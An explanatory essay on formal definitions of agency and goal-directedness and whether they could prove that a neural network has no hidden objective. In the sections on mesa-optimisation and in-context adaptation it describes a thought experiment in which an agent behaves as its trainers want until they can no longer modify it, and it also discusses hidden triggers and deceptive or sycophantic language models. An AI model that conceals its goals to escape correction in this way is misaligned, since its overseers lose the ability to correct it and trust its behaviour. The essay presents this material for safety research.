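# Formal definitions of agency and goals, and whether they can rule out hidden objectives in neural networks

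## What would it mean to rule out a hidden objective?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numerical settings, which a training process adjusts until the network scores well on some task. Nobody specifies the resulting behaviour directly, so the network may score well for reasons its designers did not anticipate. A hidden objective is a goal that a trained network pursues but that its designers neither intended nor noticed. Testers can look for one by watching the network act or by examining its internal workings, but if they find nothing, they may have looked in the wrong place. A proof that no such goal exists would give more assurance, but it would require a precise definition of having a goal, and the several formal definitions that exist conflict with one another.

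*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of the problem. The researchers trained a network to steer a simulated mouse through mazes, with a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese. In nearly all the training mazes, the cheese was in the top left corner, and the network learned to get there. When the cheese was elsewhere in test mazes, the mouse still navigated competently, but it went to the corner instead of the cheese. Their standard training method kept producing networks that did this until about one in ten training mazes had the cheese away from the corner.

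Training can produce a mouse that heads for the corner instead of the cheese because the two objectives earn nearly the same reward. Suppose the cheese is somewhere else in one maze out of a hundred. A mouse that always heads for the corner then loses at most 0.01 in average reward, and a training process that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score may stop there. In the maze experiment, the researchers had put the cheese in the corner themselves, so they knew what to test. For a large system, nobody has a list of everything that coincided with success in training. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), good behaviour also becomes weaker evidence as systems grow more capable, because a system with some other objective may behave well when that serves its objective.

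The worry predates the experiments. A short history on the Alignment Forum, *mesa optimization*, mentions an early mailing-list thread by Wei Dai and then Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, an article probably from 2016. Arbital's example was natural selection, which selected for reproduction and produced brains whose goals later diverged from it. The standard account is *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which separates what training has shaped a system to do from what the system itself optimises for, if anything. On its definition, a system optimises only if it searches internally for options that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without pursuing anything, since its designer did all the optimising. A network trained to reach doors in mazes where every door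 is red, however, might have learned to reach either doors or red things.

Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that there was no "general and precise definition" of an optimiser. They also mentioned, as an extreme possibility, a training process that proves properties of the learned algorithm as it selects it. Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in trained networks in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In one, a mouse in a maze ran to a corner instead of to the cheese. Abram Demski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) criticised researchers for concentrating on rebutting particular stories about how bad goals might arise. Demski saw the core problem as the lack of any argument that rules such goals out.

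### Policies, utilities and causes

An even simpler mouse example is enough to explain the few concepts that the formal work uses. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) has a running example in which a mouse stands in the middle of a short corridor, with cheese to the left or right with equal probability. The mouse sees which side the cheese is on, takes one step, and either gets the cheese or does not.

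A policy is the rule a system uses to turn what it observes into actions. "Step towards the cheese" and "step right whatever you see" are both policies. The rule can be random, as in "step towards the cheese with probability 0.8". Once training has ended and the rule no longer changes, it is a frozen policy.

A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for the outcomes the system is supposed to prefer. If cheese counts as +1 and no cheese as −1, the mouse that always steps towards the cheese has an expected utility of 1. The mouse that does so with probability 0.8 has 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the mouse that always steps right has 0, because it finds cheese half the time.

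A Markov decision process is a standard way to write down the whole task. It lists the states the world can be in, the actions available, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and the reward. "Markov" means that, given the present state and action, earlier history doesn't change those probabilities. The corridor has two starting states (cheese left, cheese right), two actions and four end states. A maze can be described in the same way, but it takes many steps instead of one.

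A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Here the position of the cheese affects the mouse's step, and position and step together determine whether the mouse eats. An intervention changes one variable from outside to see what else changes, and its result can differ from what observation alone would show. When the cheese-following mouse is only observed, it eats whenever it steps right. If someone puts it on the right regardless of where the cheese is, it eats half the time. The intervention cuts the arrow from the cheese to the step, which removes the correlation that came through that arrow.

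The philosopher Daniel Dennett coined the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. On his account, we may attribute a goal to a system when doing so helps predict its behavior, though *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) disputes that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively.

### The statement sought

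Write π for the frozen policy of the network, U for a utility function and U* for the intended one. Let H be the hypothesis class, meaning the set of candidate utility functions under consideration, and let E be a set of environments. G(π, U, e) is the goal-directedness of π towards U in environment e, by whatever measure one has chosen, and τ is a small tolerance. The claim that the network has no hidden objective then takes this form:

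> For every environment e in E, and every U in H other than U* and its near equivalents in e: G(π, U, e) ≤ τ.

The exception for near equivalents exists partly because a utility function has no natural units. One that assigns 10 to cheese and 4 to no cheese expresses the same preference as one that assigns +1 and −1. A second, less obvious reason appears once the statement includes numbers.

For G, we use maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a measure from MacDermott and colleagues. MEG is roughly how much better we can predict a policy by assuming it optimises U, at some level of competence, than by assuming it acts at random. For a single choice between left and right, it ranges from 0 to log 2, about 0.69. We let H contain only two functions, "get the cheese" (intended) and "end up on the right" (not intended), and compare two mice in two environments.

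| | Cheese always on the right | Cheese on either side equally often |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse that follows the cheese | cheese 0.69, right side 0.69 | cheese 0.69, right side 0 |
| Mouse that always steps right | cheese 0.69, right side 0.69 | cheese 0, right side 0.69 |

When the cheese is always on the right, the two mice behave identically, so no measure of their behaviour in that setting could distinguish them. Even the faultless mouse scores 0.69 on the unintended function. If a statement ruling out a hidden objective required a lower score, no faultless mouse would meet it.

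Under Abdel Sadek and colleagues' definition, an environment does not distinguish a proxy goal from the true goal if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. If such proxies count as near equivalents in that environment, the cheese-following mouse passes in both columns. The other mouse passes only in the first, so the verdict on it depends entirely on whether somebody thought to include the second environment in E.

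### What the statement needs

The claim that a network has no hidden objective needs a measure, a hypothesis class, a range of situations and an upper bound before it can be proved.

Many measures, or at least ideas for them, already exist. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) compares its own definition of an agent with seven earlier characterisations, from cybernetics to economics. A safety proof does not need a measure that exactly matches the everyday notion of a goal. Demski calls a definition "tight" if it covers more than necessary, so that ruling out everything it covers also rules out the dangerous thing. An overly broad definition makes the proof harder or impossible, but an overly narrow one is worse because a network could satisfy the theorem and still pursue a dangerous goal.

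The hypothesis class can also be too large or too small. If it contains every possible function, everything counts as having a goal. Hubinger and colleagues point out that even a bottle cap perfectly optimises the function that gives 1 for whatever a bottle cap does and 0 for anything else. Similarly, any deterministic policy gets the maximum MEG score with respect to its own actions, which is why MacDermott and colleagues think measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would tell us little. If the class is too small, it may leave out the variable the network is steering. The score is then low because that variable was never tested, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness.

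The range of situations has to extend beyond training, as a thought experiment in Hubinger and colleagues shows. An agent on a small grid has the goal of reaching corner B, while its trainers reward corner A. It runs five times, and the trainers can modify it only after the first two runs. If it goes to B straight away, they correct it and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice, it keeps its goal and can reach B in the remaining three runs. An agent that understands its situation therefore does better by waiting, and it would appear perfectly trained in any measurement taken during the first two runs. The same difficulty arises with a trigger, a rare input on which a system behaves differently than it does everywhere else. The statement also covers every environment rather than an average over them for this reason, since, as Demski observes, a guarantee that errors are very rare still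 allows one error at a very important moment.

Showing that a goal is absent requires an upper bound on goal-directedness, meaning a number that the true score cannot exceed. When the candidate functions come from a neural network, the algorithm of MacDermott and colleagues searches for the one that best predicts the policy but may not find it, so the score it returns is a lower bound. That is enough to show that a goal is present, but a low score could also mean that the search failed.

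A tolerance means little without a stated number of decisions, because MEG adds up over decisions. A mouse that steps right 60% of the time, whatever it sees, scores only 0.02 on "end up on the right" for a single step, which is within a tolerance of 0.05. Over a hundred such steps, it scores 2.

### Three strengths of the claim

"No hidden objective" can mean claims of quite different strength. The strongest is that the network has no goal at all, which requires the bound to hold for every function in the class, with no exception for U*. A mouse that steps at random meets this requirement but every useful mouse fails it, so the claim only makes sense for systems that should not be agents, such as an image classifier. Demski similarly distinguishes approaches that try to avoid learned optimisers altogether from those that only try to block the malign ones.

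One can instead require that the network have no goal outside a listed set. The designers list the utility functions they are willing to accept, such as "reach the cheese" and "reach the cheese quickly", and the bound must hold for every other utility function in the class.

The most modest claim is that the network has no goal concerning certain variables. MacDermott and colleagues extend their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), to this case by letting the hypothesis class be all utility functions of the chosen variables. If the variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three functions to check, one that prefers cheese, one that prefers its absence and one that is indifferent. A more serious use would be to test a content recommender that somebody suspects of trying to shift its users' preferences, without knowing in which direction. The claim is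 easy to prove when a policy cannot causally affect a variable, because its MEG towards that variable is then exactly zero. But most systems that raise concern can affect the variables that matter, so this proof rarely applies to them. The claim also covers only the chosen variables.

The last two versions have an advantage over the original wording because they avoid the word "unintended". Whether a goal is unintended depends on what people meant, which analysis of the network can't reveal. The designers usually can't write U* down either. "Fetch the cheese", for example, doesn't specify whether the mouse may gnaw through a power cable to reach it. The training reward could replace U*, since it exists as code, but Hubinger and colleagues treat the gap between the training objective and what the programmers wanted as a separate alignment problem, which a proof of this kind would not address.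 Human intentions still determine which goals are permitted or which variables are protected, but people make those choices before the proof begins, so the statement to be proved refers only to the network and its environments.

### Why a formal statement is wanted

Computers can check proofs of a statement in this form, and may be able to find them. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules, and automated provers now find many of the proofs themselves. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the AI company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, a kind of work that used to take experts years. Britain's Safeguarded AI programme, whose thesis Ammann (2026) wrote, aims to greatly increase the speed and scale of AI-enabled mathematical modelling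 and formal verification. If proofs are getting easier to find, the main difficulty is formulating a statement worth proving.

Checking does make a difference. Of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 45% came with code for the proof checker Lean, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A sign error has since invalidated three of the papers, none of which came with Lean code. Xena still advises readers to run some tests on AI-written Lean code before relying on the claim attached to it. A checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to judge whether that statement means what readers take it to mean. In most of mathematics the definitions were settled long ago, but the ones needed for hidden objectives are still missing, beginning with G.

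## Does a system have a goal if it would act differently when the consequences change?

One candidate for G rests on testing whether a system behaves differently once it has had a chance to learn that its actions now have different consequences. Kenton and colleagues built the first formal causal definition of an agent on this idea. Roughly, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in another way. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit meets the definition, because it would charge a different price if its customers became more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe and block it does not, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues use the rock against the idea that a goal is whatever compresses a description of behaviour, since that idea depends only on what a system actually does.

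### Variables and the rules behind them

Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. Unlike the mouse in the corridor, it cannot see the cheese, and the floor is icy. It chooses left or right (D), ends up on one side (X), and either gets the cheese (U = 1) or doesn't (U = 0). With probability p = 0.75 the mouse goes the way it chose, and otherwise it slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9.

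D, X and U are object-level variables, which describe what happens in a single run. Each has a mechanism variable, which represents the rule that sets it. The rule for X is the slip parameter p, the rule for U is the cheese parameter q, and the rule for D is the mouse's policy. A mechanised causal graph contains both kinds of variable and allows arrows from one rule to another. The usual assumption in causal modelling, that no such arrows exist, fails when there is an agent, because a sensible mouse's policy depends on how the ice behaves. The assumption does hold for the rule relating altitude to temperature, which is the same in every country.

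Suppose the mouse runs the course many times. If an experimenter intervenes on a rule by changing p for every run, the mouse can learn that the ice is different and alter its policy. The mouse has no chance to adapt if the experimenter instead intervenes on the object-level variable X, by putting the mouse on the left square in one run after it has settled on a policy.

### Finding the mouse's goal by experiment

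A mouse that tries to step right gets the cheese with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7. The second term is the chance that it slips left and the cheese is there. Trying to step left gives a probability of 0.3, so a mouse that wants cheese and has learned the odds tries to step right.

Algorithm 1 draws the mechanised causal graph. For each pair of variables, it holds everything outside the pair fixed, varies one variable and checks whether the other changes. Setting q to 0.1 reverses the odds and the mouse switches to left, so the algorithm draws an arrow from the U-rule to the D-rule. Setting p to 0.25, with q back at 0.9, also reverses the odds, because a mouse that wants to arrive on the right should now aim left, so the algorithm draws an arrow from the X-rule to the D-rule. A milder change, such as setting p to 0.6, would not reveal this arrow, because stepping right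 would still succeed with probability 0.58 and the mouse would carry on as before.

The mouse responds to both the ice and the cheese, but it cares about the ice only because the ice affects whether it gets the cheese. The algorithm separates the two with structural mechanism interventions, which set a variable's rule so that the variable no longer depends on its object-level parents. Setting p to 0.5 does this for X, because the mouse then lands on either side equally often whatever it chose. Setting q to 0.5 does the same for U.

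An arrow from one rule to another is terminal if it passes two tests. For the arrow from the U-rule to the D-rule, they work like this:

- The D-rule must still respond to the U-rule after the experimenter has cut U off from everything U affects. In this graph U affects nothing, so there is nothing to cut, and the mouse still responds.
- The D-rule must stop responding once the experimenter has cut D off from everything D affects. With p at 0.5 the mouse gets the cheese half the time whatever it does and wherever the cheese usually is, so it has no reason to change its policy.

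The arrow from the X-rule fails the first test. When q is 0.5, the mouse's position no longer affects its chance of eating, so the mouse no longer responds to the ice.

Algorithm 2 then uses the terminal arrows to assign roles. D is a decision because a terminal arrow enters its rule, U is a utility because a terminal arrow leaves its rule, and X is neither. If there are several decisions and utilities, the algorithm assigns those connected by terminal arrows to the same agent.

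The table compares the cheese-seeking mouse with one that wants to end up on the right-hand square and one whose policy is frozen at "step right". An indifferent mouse steps right by default.

| Slip and cheese parameters | Adaptive, wants cheese | Adaptive, wants the right square | Frozen, steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.75, q = 0.9 | right | right | right |
| p = 0.75, q = 0.1 | left | right | right |
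| p = 0.25, q = 0.9 | left | left | right |
| p = 0.25, q = 0.5 | right (indifferent) | left | right |
| Result of the algorithms | D decision, U utility | D decision, X utility | no decision, no utility |

All three mice behave identically under the original settings. The interventions reveal the second mouse's objective because that mouse keeps responding to the ice when the cheese no longer depends on position. Designers who intended it to seek cheese would find that its objective is X instead of U. The result identifies the variable that matters to the mouse but not the direction of its preference, since a mouse that avoided cheese would produce the same arrows as one that sought it.

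Under this definition, a network has no hidden objective exactly when the graph contains no terminal arrow to the network's policy from the rule of any variable outside a permitted list.

### What the theorem guarantees

Kenton and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, the two algorithms recover the true causal game, meaning a causal model with certain variables marked as the decisions and utilities of particular agents. The algorithms find every decision and utility, assign each to the right agent and add nothing false.

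- Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, linked by causal paths from decisions to utilities, and no two agents' groups connect.
- Every agent chooses the best available policy in every situation, whatever the experimenter does to the rules.
- An agent facing a tie always settles it the same way, so it never switches policy for no reason.
- Terminal arrows enter only the rules of decisions. Nothing else in the system adapts in this way.
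- The experimenter can set each variable's rule to any deterministic function of its parents.

Kenton and colleagues regard the first assumption as the restrictive one and give two games that break it. In one, a human and a robot share a utility, and the algorithms merge them into a single agent. In the other, a red agent can affect its payoff only through how a blue agent adapts to the red agent's policy, and the algorithms miss the red agent. They could also miss a network that pursued a goal by influencing how its overseers respond to its general behavior.

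The second assumption looks at least as doubtful for trained networks, since no large network acts optimally in every situation. A network may fail to adapt because it can't work out what to do. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* raises this problem for behavioural tests in general, since an agent that keeps failing may lack the ability rather than the goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate the two by measuring how far a model uses its abilities, and finds that most of the tested models do not use them fully.

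A safety claim can rest on less than the full theorem, because false alarms do less harm than missed goals. Kenton and colleagues give weaker conditions under which the algorithms find any given decision but also produce some false alarms. The model must include the utility or some variable on the path to it, and that variable must matter enough to shape the agent's behaviour. Interventions that would change the best policy must be available, and the agent must be able to respond to them. Someone searching for an unknown goal cannot confirm any of these conditions in advance, because each refers to the goal.

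### Influence that a wrong graph hides

Before this work, researchers drew causal graphs of agents by hand and used them to infer safety properties. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, describes how such a graph can show what an agent has an incentive to learn or control, without a full understanding of its internal workings. An agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if arrows lead from its decision, through that variable, to its utility. This graphical incentive analysis could in principle rule out an unwanted objective at the design stage, but its conclusions are only as reliable as the graph.

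Kenton and colleagues show the danger with a content recommender. A recommender that maximises clicks may push its users towards extreme views, because extreme users are easier to predict. An earlier proposal was to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that it would gain nothing by changing those opinions. This design looks safe in the ordinary graph, because no path runs from the recommended content through the user's later opinion to the reward.

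In the mechanised graph, the arrows depend on where the user model came from. If engineers fitted it to past clicks, the data already reflect how recommended content shifts people's opinions. The graph then has an arrow from the rule for the user's later opinion to the rule for the reward, and another from the reward rule to the recommender's policy. The system would recommend different content if people were influenced differently, so by this definition its influence on them is goal-directed. If engineers instead derived the predictions so that they don't depend on how users respond to influence, the first arrow is absent. The ordinary graph is the same in both cases. Kenton and colleagues conclude that one can trust graphical incentive analysis only when no rule except a decision's has incoming arrows.

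Their other example is actor-critic learning, a standard design in reinforcement learning. A critic predicts the reward each action would bring, and an actor picks the action with the highest prediction. The action affects the state of the world, which determines the reward. The critic minimises its prediction error and the actor maximises the critic's prediction, so neither maximises reward. In 2019 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that one can reasonably draw this system with the critic as its only agent. In that graph, neither the state nor the reward lies on a path from the critic's decision to its utility, so the analysis finds no incentive to influence either, which is plainly wrong about the system as a whole.

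A numerical example shows what the experiments find instead. Suppose the reward arrives with probability 0.2 in state 0 and 0.9 in state 1. Action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.3, and action 1 does so with probability 0.8. A good critic predicts 0.41 for action 0 and 0.76 for action 1, so the actor takes action 1. If we swap the effects of the two actions but hold the critic's predictions fixed, the actor still takes action 1. It switches only after the critic revises its predictions. Algorithm 1 therefore draws an arrow from the state's rule to the critic's rule but none to the actor's, and Algorithm 2 finds two agents with different utilities.

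If the modeller leaves out the critic and its predictions, the actor's policy responds directly to the state's rule, and the coarser graph has one agent whose utility is the reward. Kenton and colleagues presented this graph as another accurate description but gave no argument for it. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proves that the one-agent graph is valid in the sense that every intervention it can express has the same effects as the corresponding intervention in the detailed model.

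A combination of parts can therefore have an objective that none of the parts has. Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how far a group acts as one agent. They simulated five countries whose 1,000 citizens vote on pollution levels, changed the citizens' preferences, and predicted the results with a model that treats each country as a single agent. Under median voting, the model's error was 88.6% lower than that of a baseline that predicted no change. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the model did 9.3% worse than the baseline. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest applying the framework to AI debate, a safety method in which models argue against each other, because debate could fail if the debaters acted as one agent with its own goal.

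### A frozen policy has no goal on this definition

The mouse in the last column of the table had no goal according to the algorithms, and the same is true of most trained networks. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a thermostat whose heater has been altered so that it cools the room. The thermostat still turns the heater on when the room is cold, and because it does not adapt, it is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together form an agent. Kenton and colleagues draw the same conclusion about reinforcement learning. The training process is an agent, but the policy it produces generally is not, because nothing changes that policy after training.

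A system can therefore be judged "no agent" and still competently pursue a bad goal. Even the corridor mouse that always steps towards the cheese it sees has a frozen policy. On ice that always carried it to the opposite side, it would keep stepping towards the cheese and never eat. It has no goal under the causal definition, yet it gets the highest possible MEG score for seeking cheese. A frozen policy doesn't have to be simple either, since *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that a policy able to reach many multi-step goals encodes a model of its environment.

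Kenton and colleagues recommend examining a network together with its training to detect goal-directed behaviour, and hold that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. Tom Everitt, one of the team, wrote in the discussion of their Alignment Forum post that evolution under other conditions would have given people other spinal reflexes, so one can trace a reflex back to a decision that evolution made. But this approach finds the wrong goal when the objective is hidden. The maze mouse, for example, learned to run to the top left corner. If the experimenter moves the cheese in all the training mazes and trains again, the new network goes wherever the cheese now is. Because training adapts to the location of the cheese, the algorithms would report cheese as the utility, even though the original network still runs to the corner.

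Jørgensen and colleagues come closest to proving that agency is absent, but their result has the same gap. They observe that every variable counts as an agent with a constant utility function, since any behaviour is optimal when all outcomes are worth the same. To exclude such cases, they call an agent non-trivial only if some change to the other rules would change how it responds to its inputs. They then prove that a component of a valid coarse model is not a non-trivial agent if the rules of its parts never respond to any other rule and the coarse model preserves every distinction among the component's inputs. They call this a first example of a theorem that rules out agency at a higher level. A network with frozen weights satisfies the condition on rules however it behaves, even if it sabotages its users at every opportunity.

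*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem in practice by loosening the test. Under its definition, an agent intends an outcome if it would no longer prefer its action once another action was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. For example, suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He would not light the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intends to get the money. He would still light it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

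Ward and colleagues apply a behavioural version of their test for intention to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to reach a coin at its right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues had found that an agent trained on ordinary levels ignores a coin placed in front of it and runs on to the end. Its behaviour does not change when it is guaranteed the coin, so it did not intend to get it. An agent trained with coins in many places stops heading for the end once it has a coin in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin. Although both agents have frozen weights, the test works because they can see the coin and Ward and colleagues treat changed behaviour as a changed policy. It would not work for a change that the agent cannot observe, such as a rewired heater.

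Even this version does not show that an outcome was not a reason for the system's behavior. An outcome can be one of several reasons that are insufficient separately, so ruling it out strictly requires testing every minimal set of outcomes that contains it. With twenty variables, over half a million sets contain any given one. Ward and colleagues call this testing infeasible in practice and claim only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself.

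### Does adapting within a conversation change the verdict?

A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, but its output depends on the whole conversation so far. Similarly, a network with fixed weights that controls the mouse on the ice and remembers earlier runs might begin to aim left after repeatedly slipping the wrong way. Its policy can be called frozen, because the function from its whole history to its next step never changed. But if a single run counts as the game, the policy adapted, because the mouse learned about the ice from earlier runs.

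Kenton and colleagues make the latter choice for a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown payoffs. When they remove the earlier picks and payoffs from the graph, an arrow from the payoff's rule to the program's policy remains, so the program counts as an agent. By the same reasoning, a language model can be an agent with respect to any change it can learn about from its context. *Agency from a causal perspective*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, places language models at the highest of Dennett's four levels of adaptation because people can teach them things in the prompt. The levels, from lowest to highest, are evolution, experience, planning and learning from others.

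Language models are not the only such systems. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) contrasts the thermostat with robotic grippers that adjust their policy when one finger becomes less responsive. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes a continuum from software that follows a fixed procedure to systems that work out a course of action while running. For the latter, the specific policy does not exist in advance, so verification has to cover the process that generates policies. The frozen-policy problem is therefore less severe for current AI agents than for the game-playing networks of 2022.

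Ward and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 by rewriting its prompts. When asked whether someone with a suspected heart attack should chew aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the prompt added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to get medical help. They also instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". GPT-4 stopped hinting once the user said it, but continued if the user said "apple".

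A third test went wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Read literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what it was translating until the user named it, or that the added sentence may have shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. In both cases, the intervention changed more than the outcome it was meant to guarantee. An experimenter can change the slip parameter alone, but every sentence added to a prompt also introduces other information.

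Rewriting the prompt also can't show whether the goal the test has found is the model's own. GPT-4 tried to elicit "banana" because its instructions told it to. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) discusses the same problem in experiments on deception by language models. Some of its experiments gave evidence of a causal mechanism behind the deception, but none could show that the deceptive objective was the model's own, because an objective supplied entirely from outside would produce the same behaviour. The paper identifies no existing experiment that settles the question. Even when a goal is the model's own, it may be unclear what that goal is. MacDermott and colleagues mention a sycophantic model that adapts its answers to the user's political leanings. Its goal might be to please the user or to get more reward.

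A model that does not respond is a more serious difficulty for ruling out a goal. Its policy may stay the same because it has no goal concerning the variable, because it did not believe or understand the change, or because it could not act on it. A model might also keep its behaviour constant on purpose to hide a goal, like the agent in Hubinger and colleagues' thought experiment that went to the trainers' corner until they could no longer modify it. Adaptation in context can reveal goals that the frozen-policy verdict would miss, but a lack of adaptation is only weak evidence that a goal is absent.

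### Goals outside the chosen variables

Whether the algorithms label a variable a decision or a utility depends on which other variables the modeller included. Kenton and colleagues use the example of a thermometer's blueprint, the thermometer itself, and the correctness of its readings. When the model includes all three, the blueprint is the decision and correctness is the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the blueprint is left out, and the utility if correctness is left out. In general, leaving out a utility turns its parents into utilities, and leaving out a decision turns its children into decisions.

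All of these descriptions of the thermometer are correct, but the choice between them can seriously affect a safety claim. Suppose a model of the mouse on the ice includes only its choice and its position. The cheese-seeking mouse still aims left when the ice becomes treacherous, and position now affects nothing else in the graph, so the algorithms identify being on the right as the mouse's goal. They give the same result for a mouse that really does want the right-hand square. This error could raise a false alarm about the cheese-seeking mouse, even though nothing is wrong with it.

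The opposite error gives false reassurance. Suppose a sales assistant satisfies customers only to gain access to their accounts, and the graph includes customer satisfaction but nothing about accounts. The assistant adapts to whatever satisfies customers, and nothing in the graph is downstream of satisfaction, so the algorithms label satisfaction, the goal the designers intended, as the utility. The algorithms can't detect a hidden objective downstream of the intended one until somebody adds the right variable.

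Kenton and colleagues say in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* that their algorithm finds agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that every way of measuring agency depends on conditions of this kind.

Ryan Carey, who also works on causal models of incentives, objected in the Alignment Forum discussion that the modeller has to choose more than the variables. The modeller must also decide which physical processes count as a policy, and which of the things that shape the policy count as representing its influence on the world. Carey doubted that these questions have objectively right answers and concluded that the work shows how hard it is to identify agents more than it shows how to do it. Everitt agreed that the method relies on such a division, but replied that its main value is conceptual and that whether practical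 algorithms exist is "almost irrelevant".

### How many experiments an absent arrow takes

Using the method as a proof does require the experiments, and showing that an arrow is absent takes far more of them than showing that one is present. One pair of settings under which the policy changes is enough to draw an arrow. Leaving it out requires finding no change under any setting of the other variables. Zachary Kenton estimated, without having studied it closely, that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs of variables does grow at that rate, but the number of settings grows much faster. Twenty variables with two values each give 380 ordered pairs and 262,144 settings of the other variables for each pair, or about 100 million comparisons. Faster methods exist, but they need further assumptions about the system. If a policy adapts only when a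 trigger is present, very few of those comparisons would reveal its arrow.

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how far careful observation can replace some of the interventions. They make two strong assumptions in the observer's favour: the agent maximises a known utility, and its beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the environment where it has been observed. They then ask which actions the observer can rule out after an intervention nobody has tried.

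Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to maximise the chance of a good outcome. A blood-pressure variable has the value 1 in 40% of patients, and the AI will now treat people after another drug has set their value to 1. In the data, 40% of all patients given treatment 1 both had that value and had a good outcome, compared with 20% for treatment 0. Nobody has observed what would happen to the other 60% of patients if a drug changed their blood pressure. Depending on what the AI believes about them, it could expect treatment 1 to succeed between 40% and 100% of the time, and treatment 0 between 20% and 80%. Because the ranges overlap, an observer can't rule out either choice. Bellot and colleagues construct two sets of beliefs that fit all the observed behaviour but lead to opposite treatments.

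The ranges shrink as the new situation becomes more common in the data. If nine patients in ten had the relevant blood pressure, each range would be only ten percentage points wide, and a clear difference between the treatments would show which one the AI would choose. For a trigger that almost never occurs in the data, each range runs from nearly 0 to nearly 100%, so we can't tell from observation how the system would act when the trigger occurs.

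## Is a goal a shorter description of what a system does?

On the causal definition, a frozen policy has no goal, however competently it steers. Another family of definitions needs only a record of behaviour, so it can attribute goals to frozen policies too. Under these definitions, a system is an agent when "it optimises this" describes its behaviour more briefly than a table of responses does. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this comparison into a probability calculation. It contrasts agents with devices, which are systems better described by a direct rule from inputs to outputs.

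Three of Dennett's examples illustrate when a goal is a shorter description of what a system does. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it falls along a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because its mechanism ("heat when cold") and its goal ("keep the room near the set temperature") take about equally long to describe. The policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, only maps board positions to moves. Describing it as a mechanism means listing a huge number of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words.

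Length matters because, as with the bottle cap, almost any behaviour is optimal for some contrived goal. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove that every deterministic policy is the only optimal one for some combination of goal and beliefs. They describe this result as a challenge for the approach in the earlier paper, which McGregor also worked on, and acknowledge that their own framework doesn't yet provide a way to tell which attributions are better than others. Description length is one way to rank them, since a goal that just restates the policy is about as long as the policy.

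### Two mixtures and Bayes' rule

An efficient code uses about log₂(1/P) bits for an event of probability P. A model that gives the observed behaviour a higher probability therefore describes it in fewer bits.

Write x for the inputs a system has received and y for its outputs. The device mixture averages over a set of response rules d. Each has a prior weight w_d, which is its probability before any behaviour has been observed:

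> M_d(y | x) = Σ w_d · d(y | x)

The agent mixture averages over utility functions u in the same way:

> M_g(y | x) = Σ w_u · π_u(y | x)

Here π_u is an imperfect optimiser of u. At each step it takes one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Nobody knows the error rate ε in advance, so the calculation averages over all its possible values. The two mixtures start with a probability of one half each, and Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the probability after the observations:

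> P(agent | y, x) = M_g(y | x) / (M_g(y | x) + M_d(y | x))

MacDermott and colleagues say this work is the closest to their own measure, MEG, which compares a goal with random behaviour rather than with a table of responses.

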